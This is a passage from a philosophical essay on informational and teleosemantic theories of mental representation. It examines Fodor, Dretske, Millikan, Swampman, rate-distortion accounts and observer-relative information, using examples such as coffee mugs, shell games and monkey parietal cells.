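Measuring the information makes this harder to answer. In the chain of copying neurons, the third carries 0.20 bits about the predator, 0.32 about the first neuron and 0.53 about the second. If a neuron represents whatever it matches best, the third neuron represents the second rather than the predator. Artiga and Sebastián apply this argument to the fusiform face area, a brain region that most researchers take to represent faces. Activity there should match activity in the thalamus, an earlier stage of visual processing, better than it matches faces. The region would then represent the thalamus rather than faces.

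Eliasmith excludes causes inside the nervous system from what a brain state can represent, but that still leaves patterns of light and things that merely look like faces as candidates. Artiga and Sebastián add that his restriction excludes too much, because some brain states do represent other brain states.

The whole set of retinal patterns that dogs can produce accompanies the state as dependably as dogs do, even though no single pattern does, since dogs look different from every angle. A dog can affect the state by sight only by producing one of these patterns, and a good model of a dog can produce one with no dog present. Rupert could exclude the set on the ground that it is not a natural kind, but then no symbol his theory covers could mean such a pattern, even in a creature that had reason to think about one.

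Counting only the best sign of a thing as its representation also leaves some states with too little content. On Usher's statistical theory, a state represents a thing only if no other representation is a better sign of it. Suppose that a person follows a moving object by both sight and sound, and that the state in her visual cortex is a slightly better sign of the object's path than the state in her auditory cortex. The auditory state would then not represent the path at all, though psychologists who study how the two senses reinforce each other assume that both states do.

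### Can co-variation be everywhere and still matter?

Rupert accepts that lawful dependence permeates nature, but denies that mental representations do. On his account, a state that co-varies with something becomes a mental representation when it meets three further conditions:

- (a) It belongs to a mental system, meaning an arrangement of parts whose interaction accounts for intelligent behaviour.
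- (b) It helps to guide that behaviour partly because of what it co-varies with, for example by contributing to actions directed at that very thing.
- (c) It has this role because of distinctively cognitive processes, such as backpropagation, in which a network adjusts its connections to reduce its errors.

Suppose that a state in someone's brain co-varies with her acquaintance John. It helps cause her to say "Hi, John" when he walks in and to hand him something he had asked to borrow. If she says "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom, the same state helps to explain the mistake. Rupert compares redescribing the state's content as *John or Tom* to over-fitting, in which a statistician matches a model so closely to old data that it predicts new data badly. This is a sensible answer to the disjunction problem when mistakes are occasional. It is less clear that it helps with the droneflies, since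 a model on which the state means *bee or dronefly* might predict the predator's behaviour well.

Ramsey doubts that a relation found in thermostats and immune systems can be what makes something a representation. Rupert, replying in part to Ramsey, argues that something common can still play a special role in a particular setting. He points out that electrostatic forces act almost everywhere, yet biologists appeal to them to explain how cells transcribe DNA.

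The comparison is good, but it also shows how much Rupert concedes. No biologist thinks that electrostatic forces are enough to make something a nucleic acid. If information is like those forces, then premise 1 is false, which is the conclusion of the ubiquity argument. Rupert does answer the stronger claim that information plays no part in making something a mental representation. Grush holds a view of this kind. According to lecture slides from UC San Diego, he denies that representational status is a matter of causation, laws or information. The ubiquity argument alone does not establish that view.

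The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room cools, and the bending switches on a heater. The strip thus controls the temperature it co-varies with, which is close to what Rupert's condition (b) requires. Only (a) and (c) clearly rule it out as a representation, and neither is a condition on information. Both also depend on what cognitive scientists count as intelligent behaviour and cognitive processing. Rupert is content with that, because he expects cognitive scientists to revise the boundaries of their field. Critics will still ask why belonging to such a system should make a state stand for anything.

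Adams and Aizawa suggest in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that if a theory gives sufficient conditions for a state to mean *dog*, then any state that meets them means something, so there is no separate question of whether the state is a representation. The logic is correct, but it helps only if the conditions exclude mugs. If they require only co-variation, the surface of the mug meets them and therefore means that the room is warm.

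Rupert leaves open whether mugs and thermostats might represent in some non-mental way. Someone who accepts that they do could reject premise 5 and avoid the argument's conclusion. She would still have to explain why scientists learn so much about behaviour by asking what neurons represent, and nothing by asking what mugs represent. Since mugs carry information too, her explanation would have to appeal to something other than carrying information.

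## Can laws, learning or evolution pick out the right co-variation?

A theorist who wants to derive content from information has to discard most of the information that states carry. A good rule for choosing what to keep would imply that a coffee mug represents nothing and that a woman's brain state still means *dog* when a fox triggers it. Philosophers have looked for such a rule in normal conditions, relations between laws, learning and natural selection.

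### Normal conditions

Trees usually add a ring each year, but a tree may add none in a year of terrible weather. Twelve rings therefore mean twelve years of growth only under normal conditions. Dennis Stampe used this idea in 1977 when he proposed that, roughly, a state represents whatever causes it under what he called "fidelity conditions".

Normal conditions for recognising animals might include good light, a short distance and a clear view. In those conditions dogs but not foxes cause the woman's state, so the state means *dog* and her thought at dusk is false. The rule also excludes causes such as hallucinogenic drugs and electrodes in the brain. If she took foxes for dogs even at close range in daylight, then perhaps, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, her state would mean only *member of the dog family*, which seems right.

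Fodor raised two objections in 1984. First, if only dogs cause the state in good light, the state might mean *dog in good light* rather than *dog*. Second, even if it means *dog* in daylight, it needn't mean the same at dusk. It could equally mean *dog* by day and *dog or fox* at dusk, in which case the woman is right. Stampe needs a reason to treat the state's meaning in daylight as the standard for its meaning at dusk. He can't appeal to the state's accuracy in daylight, because whether it is accurate depends on what it means.

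Requiring normal conditions narrows what a state represents, but not enough, since a state that co-varies with dogs also co-varies with the retinal images they produce, even in good light. The requirement also doesn't exclude the co-variation found in mugs, which cool as regularly in normal conditions as trees add rings.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own repair begins with the observation that foxes cause the woman's state only because she mistakes them for dogs. If dogs could no longer cause the state, foxes could not either. But if she learned to tell foxes apart, dogs would go on causing it. On his theory, a symbol means *dog* if:

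1. It is a law that dogs cause the symbol.
2. If anything else causes the symbol, its power to do so depends on the power of dogs to do so, and not the reverse.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which link came first.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's. A trained dog salivates at a bell only because it salivated at food earlier, but salivation does not mean *food*.

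Besides error, the theory explains robustness, which a solution to the problem of error alone would leave unexplained. For example, Fodor can say that the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" makes people think of dogs only because dogs cause the same symbol.

Other causes fit Fodor's conditions less well. An electrode could presumably trigger the same neurons whether or not dogs could, so its power to trigger them does not depend on theirs. Retinal images are a bigger problem. Suppose that dogs produced only one kind of image. If dogs came to look different, they would stop causing the symbol, but the old kind of image would still cause it. If that kind of image stopped causing the symbol, dogs would stop too. By Fodor's conditions, the symbol would therefore mean the image. Real dogs produce many kinds of image, as well as barks, and no single one is essential. But then there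 may be no basic law on which all the others depend, in which case the symbol would mean nothing.

Two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, pose another problem. Before chemists could distinguish them, people took both for jade. Anything that stopped jadeite from causing the symbol would have stopped nephrite too, and vice versa. The dependence was symmetric, so the symbol could not mean either mineral. It also could not mean *jade*, because breaking the link with either mineral would have broken the link with jade.

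Several critics charge that the theory assumes what it should explain. The symbol is a neurochemical event, and it is hard to see why foxes can cause that event only because dogs can. The obvious answer is that the event means *dog* and foxes look like dogs, but this explains the dependence by appeal to the meaning, which the theory is supposed to derive from the dependence. Hilary Putnam discusses the same step in his Gifford Lectures, using the word "cat". As he presents it, Fodor's thought is that if cats did not cause people to say "cat", the most likely reason would be that the word did not refer to cats. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, finds a similar circle in Fodor's account of error as the misapplication of a symbol. She argues that the notion of applying a symbol depends on concepts the theory is meant to explain.

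A defender can reply that the three conditions refer only to causes and laws, regardless of what brings those laws about. This fairly answers the charge that the definition is circular, but it leaves the dependence unexplained. Without an explanation, there is little reason to expect brains to meet the conditions.

The theory correctly implies that a mug means nothing. Warm rooms and full cups both keep a mug hot, and neither effect depends on the other, so no law is basic. But the theory can assign meaning to a thing with only one kind of cause. If only meteorites make a certain kind of crater, such a crater would mean *meteorite*, or perhaps the shock of the impact. Fodor can exclude craters by applying his theory only to symbols in an inner language, but that assumes an answer to the status question.

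### Dretske's recruitment by learning

The height of the mercury in a simple thermometer can depend on air pressure as well as temperature, so people could use the same column to measure either. Its function determines which one it is supposed to measure. People give instruments their functions, but Dretske wanted functions that nobody had to assign.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he found them in learning. Suppose a state in a child's brain indicates dogs, which for Dretske means that when the state occurs, there is a dog. She strokes a dog, enjoys it, and becomes more likely to reach out when the state occurs again. Learning has connected the state to a movement because of what the state indicates, much as an engineer connects a metal strip to a heater because the strip's bending indicates the temperature. Dretske calls this recruitment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's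 *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, his proposal is roughly that a state represents whatever learning recruited it to indicate.

A thing can have a function it fails to perform. A diseased heart, for example, still has the function of pumping blood. If learning recruited the woman's state to indicate dogs, the state still has that function when a fox triggers it, so she is wrong about the fox. The mug represents nothing because no learning process has put its temperature in control of anything. Recruitment therefore narrows content and also answers the status question, which normal conditions could not do.

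Dretske saw that functions might not narrow content enough. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above the bacteria will lead them up to their deaths. This looks like a natural case of misrepresentation, but only if the function of the magnets is to indicate where there is little oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked correctly.

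Dretske answered that a creature which can learn has no fixed list of signs. A child can learn to recognise dogs by their bark, their smell or a lead hanging in the hall, and she can always add another sign. Dogs are what these signs have in common, so her state indicates dogs rather than any particular set of signs. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list is complete then. Dretske could appeal to signs that she might have learned, but it isn't clear that this would work.

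The theory also has trouble with the learning period. Learning can recruit a state for indicating dogs only if the state does indicate them. Dretske's strict definition of indication allows no exceptions, so foxes must not trigger the state until learning is over. Fodor asks what would have happened if the child had met a fox on the last day of her training. If the fox would have triggered the state, one could say she had learned *dog or fox*. Her teacher intended her to learn *dog*, but a naturalist cannot appeal to the teacher's intentions. Slater concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to make error possible.

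### Biosemantics and the cells in the foot

Ruth Millikan's theory, often called biosemantics, does not require reliable signals. She distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer, the system that uses it. When a beaver senses danger, it produces a signal by slapping the water with its tail, and the consumers are the nearby beavers that dive for cover. Inside a single animal, the consumer may be another part of the nervous system, such as the part that controls a frog's tongue. David Papineau uses the same distinction for monkeys' alarm calls in *Teleosemantics* (2016), and holds that the consumers' behaviour determines when a call is true.

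For Millikan, a signal means whatever had to be the case on past occasions when the consumer's response helped such consumers survive and reproduce. Diving at a tail splash helped beavers when there was danger, so the splash means danger, even if most splashes are false alarms. This gives her account an advantage over theories that look for the most dependable correlation, because a neuron that detects rare predators can mean *predator* although it is usually wrong. A predator that avoids harmless droneflies because they look like bees can also have a state that means *bee*, since avoiding the insect helped only when it could sting.

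If both dogs and foxes trigger a state, whether its response to a fox is an error depends on whose state it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes imaginary rabbits with neurons that fire when dogs are near and make the rabbits freeze. Freezing saved their ancestors from dogs, not from things that merely looked like dogs, so the neurons seem to mean *dog*. But foxes eat rabbits too. If foxes also trigger the neurons, the neurons plausibly mean something more like *predator*, and a rabbit that freezes at a fox has made no mistake.

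The woman's case is harder, because she probably learned to recognise dogs. Fodor doubts that natural selection shapes individual representations. If it did, he argues, people would have innate ideas of skyscrapers and film stars. Millikan replies that things can get their functions from the mechanisms that make them. Natural selection favoured the mechanism that camouflages an octopus, and the pattern it produces on the skin has the function of matching the seabed below, even if no octopus has ever rested there before. In the same way, an inherited mechanism for recognising kinds of animal could give a new brain state the function of identifying dogs, which would make the woman's thought about the fox false.

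Grush's example of the pressure-sensitive cells in many mammals' feet shows Millikan's theory at its best. The cells carry information about how much an animal has eaten, but natural selection, as NeuWrite West reports the example, favoured them for carrying information about the surface the animal walks on. On Millikan's theory, they therefore do not represent how much it has eaten. The mug represents nothing, because no consumer evolved to use its temperature. In these cases, at least, biosemantics avoids counting too many things as representations and giving them too much content.

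It is not always clear what natural selection favoured a state for. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which in their natural habitat are usually flies. Fodor argued that snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things were therefore equally useful, so selection could not determine which of the two contents the frog's state has. The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts thump whenever they pump, but only the pumping kept animals alive, so hearts are not for thumping. This reply rules out lunch as what the foot cells represent. It does not settle what the frog's state means, because responding to small, dark, moving things and swallowing food both helped frogs to survive.

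Millikan holds that the state means *frog food*, since the frog's response helped only when there was food to catch. Karen Neander looks instead at what the producer evolved to respond to. A frog's eyes cannot detect nutrients, so natural selection cannot have favoured them for doing so. So she holds that the state means something like *small, dark, moving thing*. She answers the problem of retinal images by arguing that visual systems respond to patterns of light as a means of responding to objects, not the other way round.

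Paul Pietroski invented the kimu as an objection to Millikan's theory. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the state and climb a hill every morning to see something red. Predators called snorfs hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorfs this way, and no kimu has ever represented red. Yet if somebody planted a red flag among the snorfs, the kimu would run towards it. Millikan accepts the result. On Neander's theory, the state represents red, which seems to better explain what the kimu would do. The two theories start from the same evolutionary history, so the history alone does not determine the content.

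Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, objects more generally to tying content to success. He is criticising Nicholas Shea, who holds that a state's content is the correlation or structural correspondence that best explains how a behaviour became reliably successful, whether through evolution, through learning or by helping an organism to persist. Rupert replies that cognitive scientists want to explain patterns of behaviour whether or not anyone would call them successes. For example, a person who has seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it is more likely to write "lamp" when listing pieces of furniture. It is odd to ask whether this is a success, but the explanation will probably mention representations. One can answer that the states involved got their contents from their role in more useful behaviour. Rupert thinks this answer is harder for Shea to give, because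 Shea requires a system to process states of the same type in the same way.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by pure chance, turns other matter there into an exact copy of his body. The copy, Swampman, goes home, greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy papers. In NeuWrite West's version, taken from Grush, the copy is of you and is reading the same words you are. Because Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, Millikan's theory implies that none of his states has content, so he has no beliefs and perceives nothing. Dretske's theory implies the same, at least until Swampman has had time to learn. Most people find this hard to believe.

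Some defenders of these teleosemantic theories try to weaken the intuition about Swampman. Everyone should agree that he cannot remember Davidson's past, however sincerely he describes it. Dretske also imagines a storm in a junkyard that happens to assemble a copy of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "gas gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. The gauge isn't broken, because nothing designed it to measure fuel, even though we are inclined to call it broken. Dretske suggests that our intuition about Swampman could be mistaken in the same way.

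Millikan, Neander and Papineau also argue that imaginary creatures are irrelevant. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and imagining a different liquid that looks and tastes the same doesn't refute them. A theory of representation likewise has to fit real creatures. Papineau grants that real Swampmen would be a serious threat.

Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that there have been real creatures with useful states that had no history of selection. At some point in evolution, a random mutation must have given a creature a state that co-varied with something important and made her respond usefully to it. Her offspring inherited the state and behaved as she did, but only their state had a history of selection. According to the teleosemantic account, only the offspring represented that thing.

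This case is real but less disturbing than Davidson's. Swampman seems to have thoughts because he talks and writes like a philosopher, whereas few people have firm intuitions about the first simple animal with a useful detector. But Peters's case isolates the issue, because the mother's state guides her behaviour exactly as the same state guides her daughter's, and it is unclear why explaining their current behaviour should require knowing the history. Teleosemanticists reply that biologists routinely classify things by history. They argue that a state that has misfired still has its content, just as a kidney that has stopped working is still a kidney. An account that does not rest on a history of selection, such as Grush's, avoids the Swampman problem but must find another standard of error.

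### Is Shannon's theory enough?

Most of these philosophers thought Shannon's theory was too weak and added something to it. Martínez (2018), in *Representations are Rate-Distortion Sweet Spots*, argues that they used too little of it. Philosophers in Dretske's tradition ask how a signal changes the probability of a state of the world, but Shannon's main results concern how accurately a receiver can reconstruct a message when the channel carries only a few bits. The number of bits is the channel's rate, and the difference between the original and the reconstruction is the distortion. Vervet monkeys, for example, have three alarm calls, for leopards, eagles and snakes. Three calls cannot describe all the ways a predator might approach, so most of the detail is lost.

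Martínez models a world with two kinds of predator. Each kind has five properties. One is present half the time, and each of the other four matches it 95% of the time. An exact description of all ten properties takes about 4.3 bits on average. A receiver with no signal has to guess and gets half of the properties wrong, but with 2 bits it gets about 96% right. The sender uses one bit for each kind and sets it to 1 if most of the five properties are present, and the receiver then acts as if all five were. The remaining 2.3 bits would correct only the last 4% of the properties.

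He calls a point like this, after which extra bits suddenly become much less useful, a sweet spot. On his proposal, a signal is a representation if two conditions hold:

- **Existence:** the system that processes the information has a sweet spot.
- **Optimality:** the signal belongs to a method of encoding and decoding that operates near it.

A signal that reports the result of a coin toss is not a representation, because each extra fraction of a bit reduces the errors smoothly, and no point offers an especially good trade-off between bits and errors. A signal that copies only one property of each predator is not a representation either. It would get nearly 7% of the properties wrong with the same 2 bits.

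On this proposal, the woman's state compresses a cluster of properties that usually occur together, such as a dog's shape, gait and bark. The fox shows enough of them at dusk to trigger the state, and the rest of her brain prepares for a dog. Her mistake is distortion. The mug represents nothing, because nothing decodes its temperature to recover such a cluster.

Efficient compression can also be evidence that a state is there to transmit information, because a by-product of other processes would be unlikely to compress information so well. Martínez (2025), in *The information-processing perspective on representation*, cites work by Palmer and colleagues on ganglion cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain. The cells keep only the information about the past that helps predict what comes next, and the researchers conclude that the cells represent the future.

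But the calculation depends on what counts as distortion. Shannon's mathematics can describe how well a signal serves a purpose only once the purpose is specified. Martínez's model gives all ten properties equal weight. If an animal cared about only one property of each kind, the sweet spot would disappear. And if a theorist could choose the measure freely, Martínez points out, any system would be efficient by some measure. He therefore expects natural selection or learning to fix the measure, and accepts that his theory is a version of teleosemantics. Even in 2018 he thought biological functions would have a place in a complete theory.

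Most of the repairs add a requirement about the role of a state. For Dretske, the state must control movement because of what it indicates. For Millikan, a consumer must have evolved to use it, and for Martínez, a decoder must recover what matters to the system. Stampe's normal conditions and Fodor's laws concern only what causes a state, and their theories have the most difficulty explaining why a mug or a crater represents nothing. Co-variation still matters in most of these theories, but it is not enough for representation, and on Millikan's it need not even be reliable.

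## How much of a signal's informational content does the observer supply?

Dretske wanted to explain minds in terms of information, so he rejected the view, held by many cognitive scientists, that information is something minds assign to otherwise meaningless events. But anyone who describes what information a signal carries must first choose a variable at each end of the correlation and decide how finely to divide it. She must also assume some probabilities, some background knowledge and a regularity that links the two ends. Any of these is an observer-supplied constraint if it comes from her and not from the system she is describing. If signals had definite contents only because of such constraints, informational semantics would be explaining thoughts in terms of a theorist's thoughts.

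### Variables and how finely to divide them

The third tone of Dretske's gear-change device narrows 100 equally likely speeds, from 0 to 99 miles per hour, to those from 25 to 49. How much information that tone carries depends on what one wants to know:

| Question about the speed | What the tone leaves open | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| What is it exactly? | 25 of the 100 speeds | 2 bits |
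| Is it below 50? | nothing | 1 bit |
| Is it an even number? | 12 even speeds and 13 odd ones | about 0.001 bits |

All three answers are correct. The last two questions each divide the 100 speeds in half, but the tone is enough to answer one and almost useless for answering the other. Some questions about the device are more natural than others because its builder cared about gears, but nobody built the brain with a question in mind.

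The observer also has to decide which signals count as different. Suppose a neuron fires twice in four successive time slots. The two spikes can fall in six different patterns. An experimenter who counts spikes treats all six as the same signal, while one who records their timing could find up to log₂ 6, or about 2.6, more bits in the differences between them.

Nature, rather than an observer, might determine which properties matter. In *Information and Semantic Cognition*, Bogdan argues that at each level of organisation, whether physical, chemical or biological, the kinds and laws of that level let only some properties make a difference. He gives the example of medical implants. Everything consists of elementary particles, so a body cannot tolerate an artificial part because the part is made of the right particles. The body must be reacting to how the part is organised and what it does.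 Similarly, when one group of nerve cells changes another, the change reflects the first group's biochemical properties and not, say, its weight.

This rules out some implausible candidates but leaves many plausible ones. An approaching hawk is a predator, a bird and a dark shape, and all three descriptions are compatible with biology. Bogdan himself says that such interactions give a system only information *from* a source, and that information *about* the source requires further facts, including facts about function.

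Other variables seem to depend on the organism but not on anyone observing it. In *On Facing up to the Semantic Challenge*, Otto Lappi argues that brown things share no physical property that distinguishes them from everything else, and that they belong together partly because of how human colour vision works. If he is right, the variable *brown* does not come from physics, but no theorist invented it either. In *Situations and Attitudes*, Barwise and Perry (1983) describe a dog, Molly, who wags her tail when she hears a member of the family and barks furiously at everybody else. Her way of dividing people into two groups explains her behaviour, even though it is no use to a passing stranger and a visiting Martian might never notice it.

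### Whose probabilities?

The blog post *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, from The Informational Turn, describes a clock whose battery runs out at 6:30 in the evening. The next day, somebody happens to look at it at exactly 6:30. The clock is right, but it does not carry the information that it is 6:30. The post gives a probability of 1/1440 that it is 6:30, because a day has 1440 minutes. This assumes that she is equally likely to look at any time of day. If she only ever looks between six and seven in the evening, the probability is 1/60. The clock fails Dretske's test either way, because the test requires a probability of 1. But for theories that measure information by degrees, the assumption about when she looks matters a good deal.

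The neuron described earlier is right 90% of the time, whether or not a predator is near. If a predator is near half the time in the mornings but only one time in twenty in the afternoons, the probability of a predator when the neuron fires is 0.90 in the morning and 0.32 in the afternoon. It is 0.77 if mornings and afternoons are equally common and one does not distinguish between them.

Dretske assumed that probabilities are objective. The Informational Turn points out that he thought they could also be read as degrees of rational expectation with little change to the formal theory. A naturalist about content should avoid that reading, since an expectation already has content. But treating probabilities as objective does not settle which of the three figures to use, because all three are real frequencies.

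The animal's own organisation might settle whether to group mornings and afternoons together. If the animal runs whenever the neuron fires, it is treating them alike, and 0.77 describes how well that policy identifies predators. If its body clock damps the response after noon, it is treating them differently. This seems a better answer than leaving the choice to a statistician, though it already appeals to what the animal does with the signal.

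Dretske's own definition requires a similar choice about which channel conditions to treat as fixed, such as the state of a voltmeter's spring. Dretske admits an "arbitrary or pragmatic element" in this choice, but he does not count it as an objection because he finds the same element in ordinary judgements about what people know. This is a reasonable defence of a theory of knowledge, but it is less convincing for a theory of content, because such a theory also has to explain people's practical interests.

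### The shell game

Dretske's best-known example of background knowledge is a shell game in which two players know that a peanut is under one of four shells. The first player has already found shells 1 and 2 empty, but the second has not seen this. Both now see that shell 3 is empty.

| | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the peanut is under shell 4, before | 1/2 | 1/4 |
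| Probability afterwards | 1 | 1/3 |
| Reduction in uncertainty about where it is | 1 bit | 0.42 bits |

The first player gets the information that the peanut is under shell 4, and the second does not. Both watched the same event, but they differ in *k*, which stands for what the receiver already knows.

Dretske denies that this makes information subjective. Given what somebody already knows, what the empty shell makes certain is a matter of fact, and neither player can change it by having a different opinion. Speed is relative in much the same way, since a passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both are facts. Dretske adds that information could flow in a world with no knowers, but not in a world without laws, however much anyone there knew.

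The Informational Turn shows how one might carry out Dretske's plan to remove *k*. One can treat the turning over of all three shells as one long signal, instead of saying that the third shell informs a player who knows about the first two. The long signal makes it certain that the peanut is under shell 4, whoever is watching.

This removes the knower, but somebody still has to decide where the signal begins. Turning over shell 3 could also count as the signal, and by itself it leaves three shells where the peanut could be. The players' knowledge that the peanut is under one of the four shells is also part of *k*, so the long signal would have to include whatever showed them that. The series can end only if some signal carries information to a receiver who knows nothing relevant. Perhaps innate mechanisms play that role, but then evolution rather than prior knowledge has narrowed the possibilities.

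Suppose that a squirrel, instead of a player, has searched under two of the four shells and keeps some physical trace of the search. When it finds the third shell empty, it runs straight to the fourth. A second squirrel without the trace starts searching at random. The difference is in the squirrels' brains, not in anyone's description of them. A theorist can therefore replace *k* with a state that need not be described as knowledge, at least when the system combines that state with the new signal. Nothing comparable fixes *k* for a mug of coffee, so what its temperature reveals about the room depends on what the person holding it knows about when it was filled.

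### Constraints and attunement

Jon Barwise, a logician, and John Perry, a philosopher, developed a theory that makes the regularity behind a signal explicit. They call the regularity a constraint. It links types of situation: a situation in which smoke is pouring from a building is of one type, and a situation in which a building is on fire is of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* writes a constraint as *T* ⇒ *T*′, which means that for every situation of type *T* there is a relevantly connected situation of type *T*′. The rule for information is then:

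*s* being of type *T* indicates that *s*′ is of type *T*′ if *T* ⇒ *T*′ and *s* is relevantly connected to *s*′.

For example, an upward-moving dot on a radar screen indicates that a plane is flying north if a constraint links such dots to northbound planes and the screen is connected to that plane.

Barwise and Perry distinguish constraints by their source. Kissing means touching because every kiss is a touch. Smoke means fire because of how nature works. A school bell means that class is over because people have agreed that it does, and a principal can break the arrangement. Any of these constraints may also be conditional, holding only in certain circumstances. The radar constraint, for example, holds only while the equipment works.

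A further fact must also connect the signal to the particular situation it carries information about. In one of Barwise and Perry's examples, a vet X-rays a limping dog called Jackie and sees that her leg is broken. The regularity between such films and broken legs shows only that whichever animal was in front of the machine has a broken leg. The film carries information about Jackie because she was that animal. Israel and Perry (1991), in *Information and Architecture*, call such facts connecting facts. In their example, the thermometers in a doctor's office are always shaken down after use and then kept somewhere cool, so a high reading indicates that the last patient had a fever. A connecting fact determines who that patient was. The vet and the doctor may need to find out such facts, but they do not create them.

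The film and the leg would be correlated even if nobody could read X-rays. The vet is attuned to this correlation, and Jackie's owner is not. Attunement doesn't require knowing any principle. A good basketball player called Sarah anticipates how the ball will fall. Barwise and Perry hold that she is attuned to a local regularity on the courts where she has played, rather than to the law of universal gravitation, because her skill would fail on the moon. On their account, attunement can come from either evolution or learning.

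This gives an attractive account of some mistakes. For most of the history of birds, nothing solid stood between a bird and anything it could see. Birds became attuned to that regularity. It holds only where there are no large panes of glass, but birds did not need to be sensitive to this condition because it was always met. A bird that hits a window is relying on the regularity where it does not hold. Similarly, a woman who mistakes a fox for a dog at dusk might be relying on a link between a certain look and dogs that holds only in better light.

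Attunement makes the organism, rather than the observer, the one that relies on a regularity, but it does not settle which regularity that is. According to Barwise and Perry, a creature attuned to the link between smoke and fire must be able to detect smoke and, when it does, respond in a way appropriate to fire. Suppose a deer runs from smoke. Running is appropriate to fire, but also to heat and to smoke itself, which can suffocate a deer. An observer who calls the deer's response appropriate to fire has chosen one description among several, and a full account would need to explain what makes that description the right one.

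### Does the solar system compute?

In 2001, Grush challenged a definition of computing that Patricia Churchland, Christof Koch and Terrence Sejnowski had published in 1990 by asking how a brain differs from the solar system. They had said that a physical system computes a function *f* when there is an "appropriate (revealing)" mapping from its inputs to *x*, and from its outputs to *y*, such that *f*(*x*) = *y*.

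Grush objected that the solar system would then compute too. Kepler's third law gives an easy illustration. Let *x* be a planet's average distance from the sun, as a multiple of the Earth's, and let *y* be the number of years it takes to go round. Then

*y* = *x*^(3/2).

Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as Earth, and it takes 5.2^(3/2), or about 11.9, years to complete an orbit. If one treats the distance as an input and the period as an output, the solar system computes the function that raises a number to the power 3/2. Astronomers have found this mapping revealing, so requiring a mapping to be "revealing" does not exclude the solar system. The requirement also creates the problem of dependence on an observer, since a mapping can only be revealing to somebody.

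Grush called a correspondence between a neural process and an algorithm a-semantics, though he thought there was nothing semantic about it. He contrasted it with e-semantics, a correspondence with things in the environment, which he thought neuroscience needed.

Grush's first case was a computer model of a bullfrog's ganglion cell, a type of nerve cell, which Koch had discussed in 1990. *On Facing up to the Semantic Challenge* quotes Grush as finding nothing in this work beyond simulating a system and testing the simulation, as physicists, economists and weather forecasters routinely do. A model of a storm can be excellent even though the storm represents nothing. The model of the cell may be just as good, but its success is no evidence that the cell processes information about the world.

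In 1988 the three neuroscientists had suggested a stronger requirement, which their 1990 definition leaves out. They wrote that a computational explanation, unlike a mechanical or causal one, refers to the information content of physical signals and to how those signals "are used to accomplish a task". The planets' distances from the sun are not used for any task, so they would not meet this requirement.

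The other case, David Zipser and Richard Andersen's 1988 study of how monkeys locate objects, is harder to dismiss. A spot of light stimulates different parts of the retina when the eyes turn, so the brain has to combine the image's position on the retina with the direction of the eyes. Considering only left and right simplifies this to adding two angles. If a monkey's eyes point 20° to the left and a spot appears 10° to the right of where it is looking, the spot is 10° to the left of straight ahead.

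According to NeuWrite West, a monkey looked at nine different points with its head still, while the researchers moved a spot so that it always stimulated the same part of the retina. A cell in the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain, responded quite differently depending on where the monkey was looking. The researchers then built an artificial network that took as inputs the positions of the eyes and of the image on the retina. Its output was the position of the spot relative to the head. Units in the middle of the network came to respond much as the real cells did.

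Here the variables do concern the world outside, or at least where things are in relation to the monkey's head. The network's resemblance to the brain is evidence about how the cells might combine their inputs. But the researchers decided what the network's output stood for, and the network would run the same way if somebody relabelled that output as the total rent from two houses. If the cells represent the spot's position and not merely a sum, that must be because of the role they play in the monkey, which the resemblance does not establish.

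### Who can see both ends?

Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist, has argued that correlations cannot make a state a representation for the system that has it. An experimenter recording from a monkey's brain can see both a spot on a screen and the trace from an electrode, and can note that they go together. The brain has the activity of its cells, but it cannot compare that activity with the spot because it has no separate access to the spot. If the brain had to know about the correlation to interpret the activity, it would already need to represent the spot.

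Brette (2015), in *Philosophy of the Spike*, makes a similar complaint about the dispute over whether the brain uses the rate or the timing of neural firing as a code. He thinks the question adopts the viewpoint of an outside observer who checks whether rates and times vary with stimuli. Both could do so, just as an engine's noise and its fuel supply both vary with the position of the accelerator. He would rather ask which of them has a causal role in neural activity. He concludes that the rate-based view is a convenient methodological assumption with almost no evidence or theory behind it.

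*Computers, meaning, and consciousness* takes the worry much further. Neurons cause other neurons to fire, and scientists describe some of this activity as detecting edges or calculating probabilities. The paper argues that these descriptions are entirely the scientists' interpretation, and that without decoding, a working brain contains no more meaning than a book does.

A correlation can matter to an organism even though, as Bickhard rightly says, the organism cannot compare its inner states with the world from outside. The basketball player only needs to be built or trained so that her throws succeed because a regularity holds. She does not need to represent that regularity. Similarly, the bird at the window suffers when a regularity fails, even though it never represented that regularity. Bickhard's objection does refute the idea that a correlation supplies an interpretation by itself.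 Some process in the organism has to depend on the correlation holding.

The comparison with a book also seems hasty, because the parts of a brain, unlike printed pages, respond to one another and move a body. This difference does not depend on a decoder outside the brain, though whether it is enough for meaning is disputable.

### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, accepts that theorists' purposes help determine what they say brain states represent, and she does not find this troubling. On her view, a computational theory proper describes a mechanism and the mathematical function it computes, which is addition in the simplified version of the monkey's task. Both the mechanism and the function are real. Saying that the sum represents a spot's position relative to the head adds a gloss, which shows how performing that addition helps the monkey find things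 in its normal surroundings.

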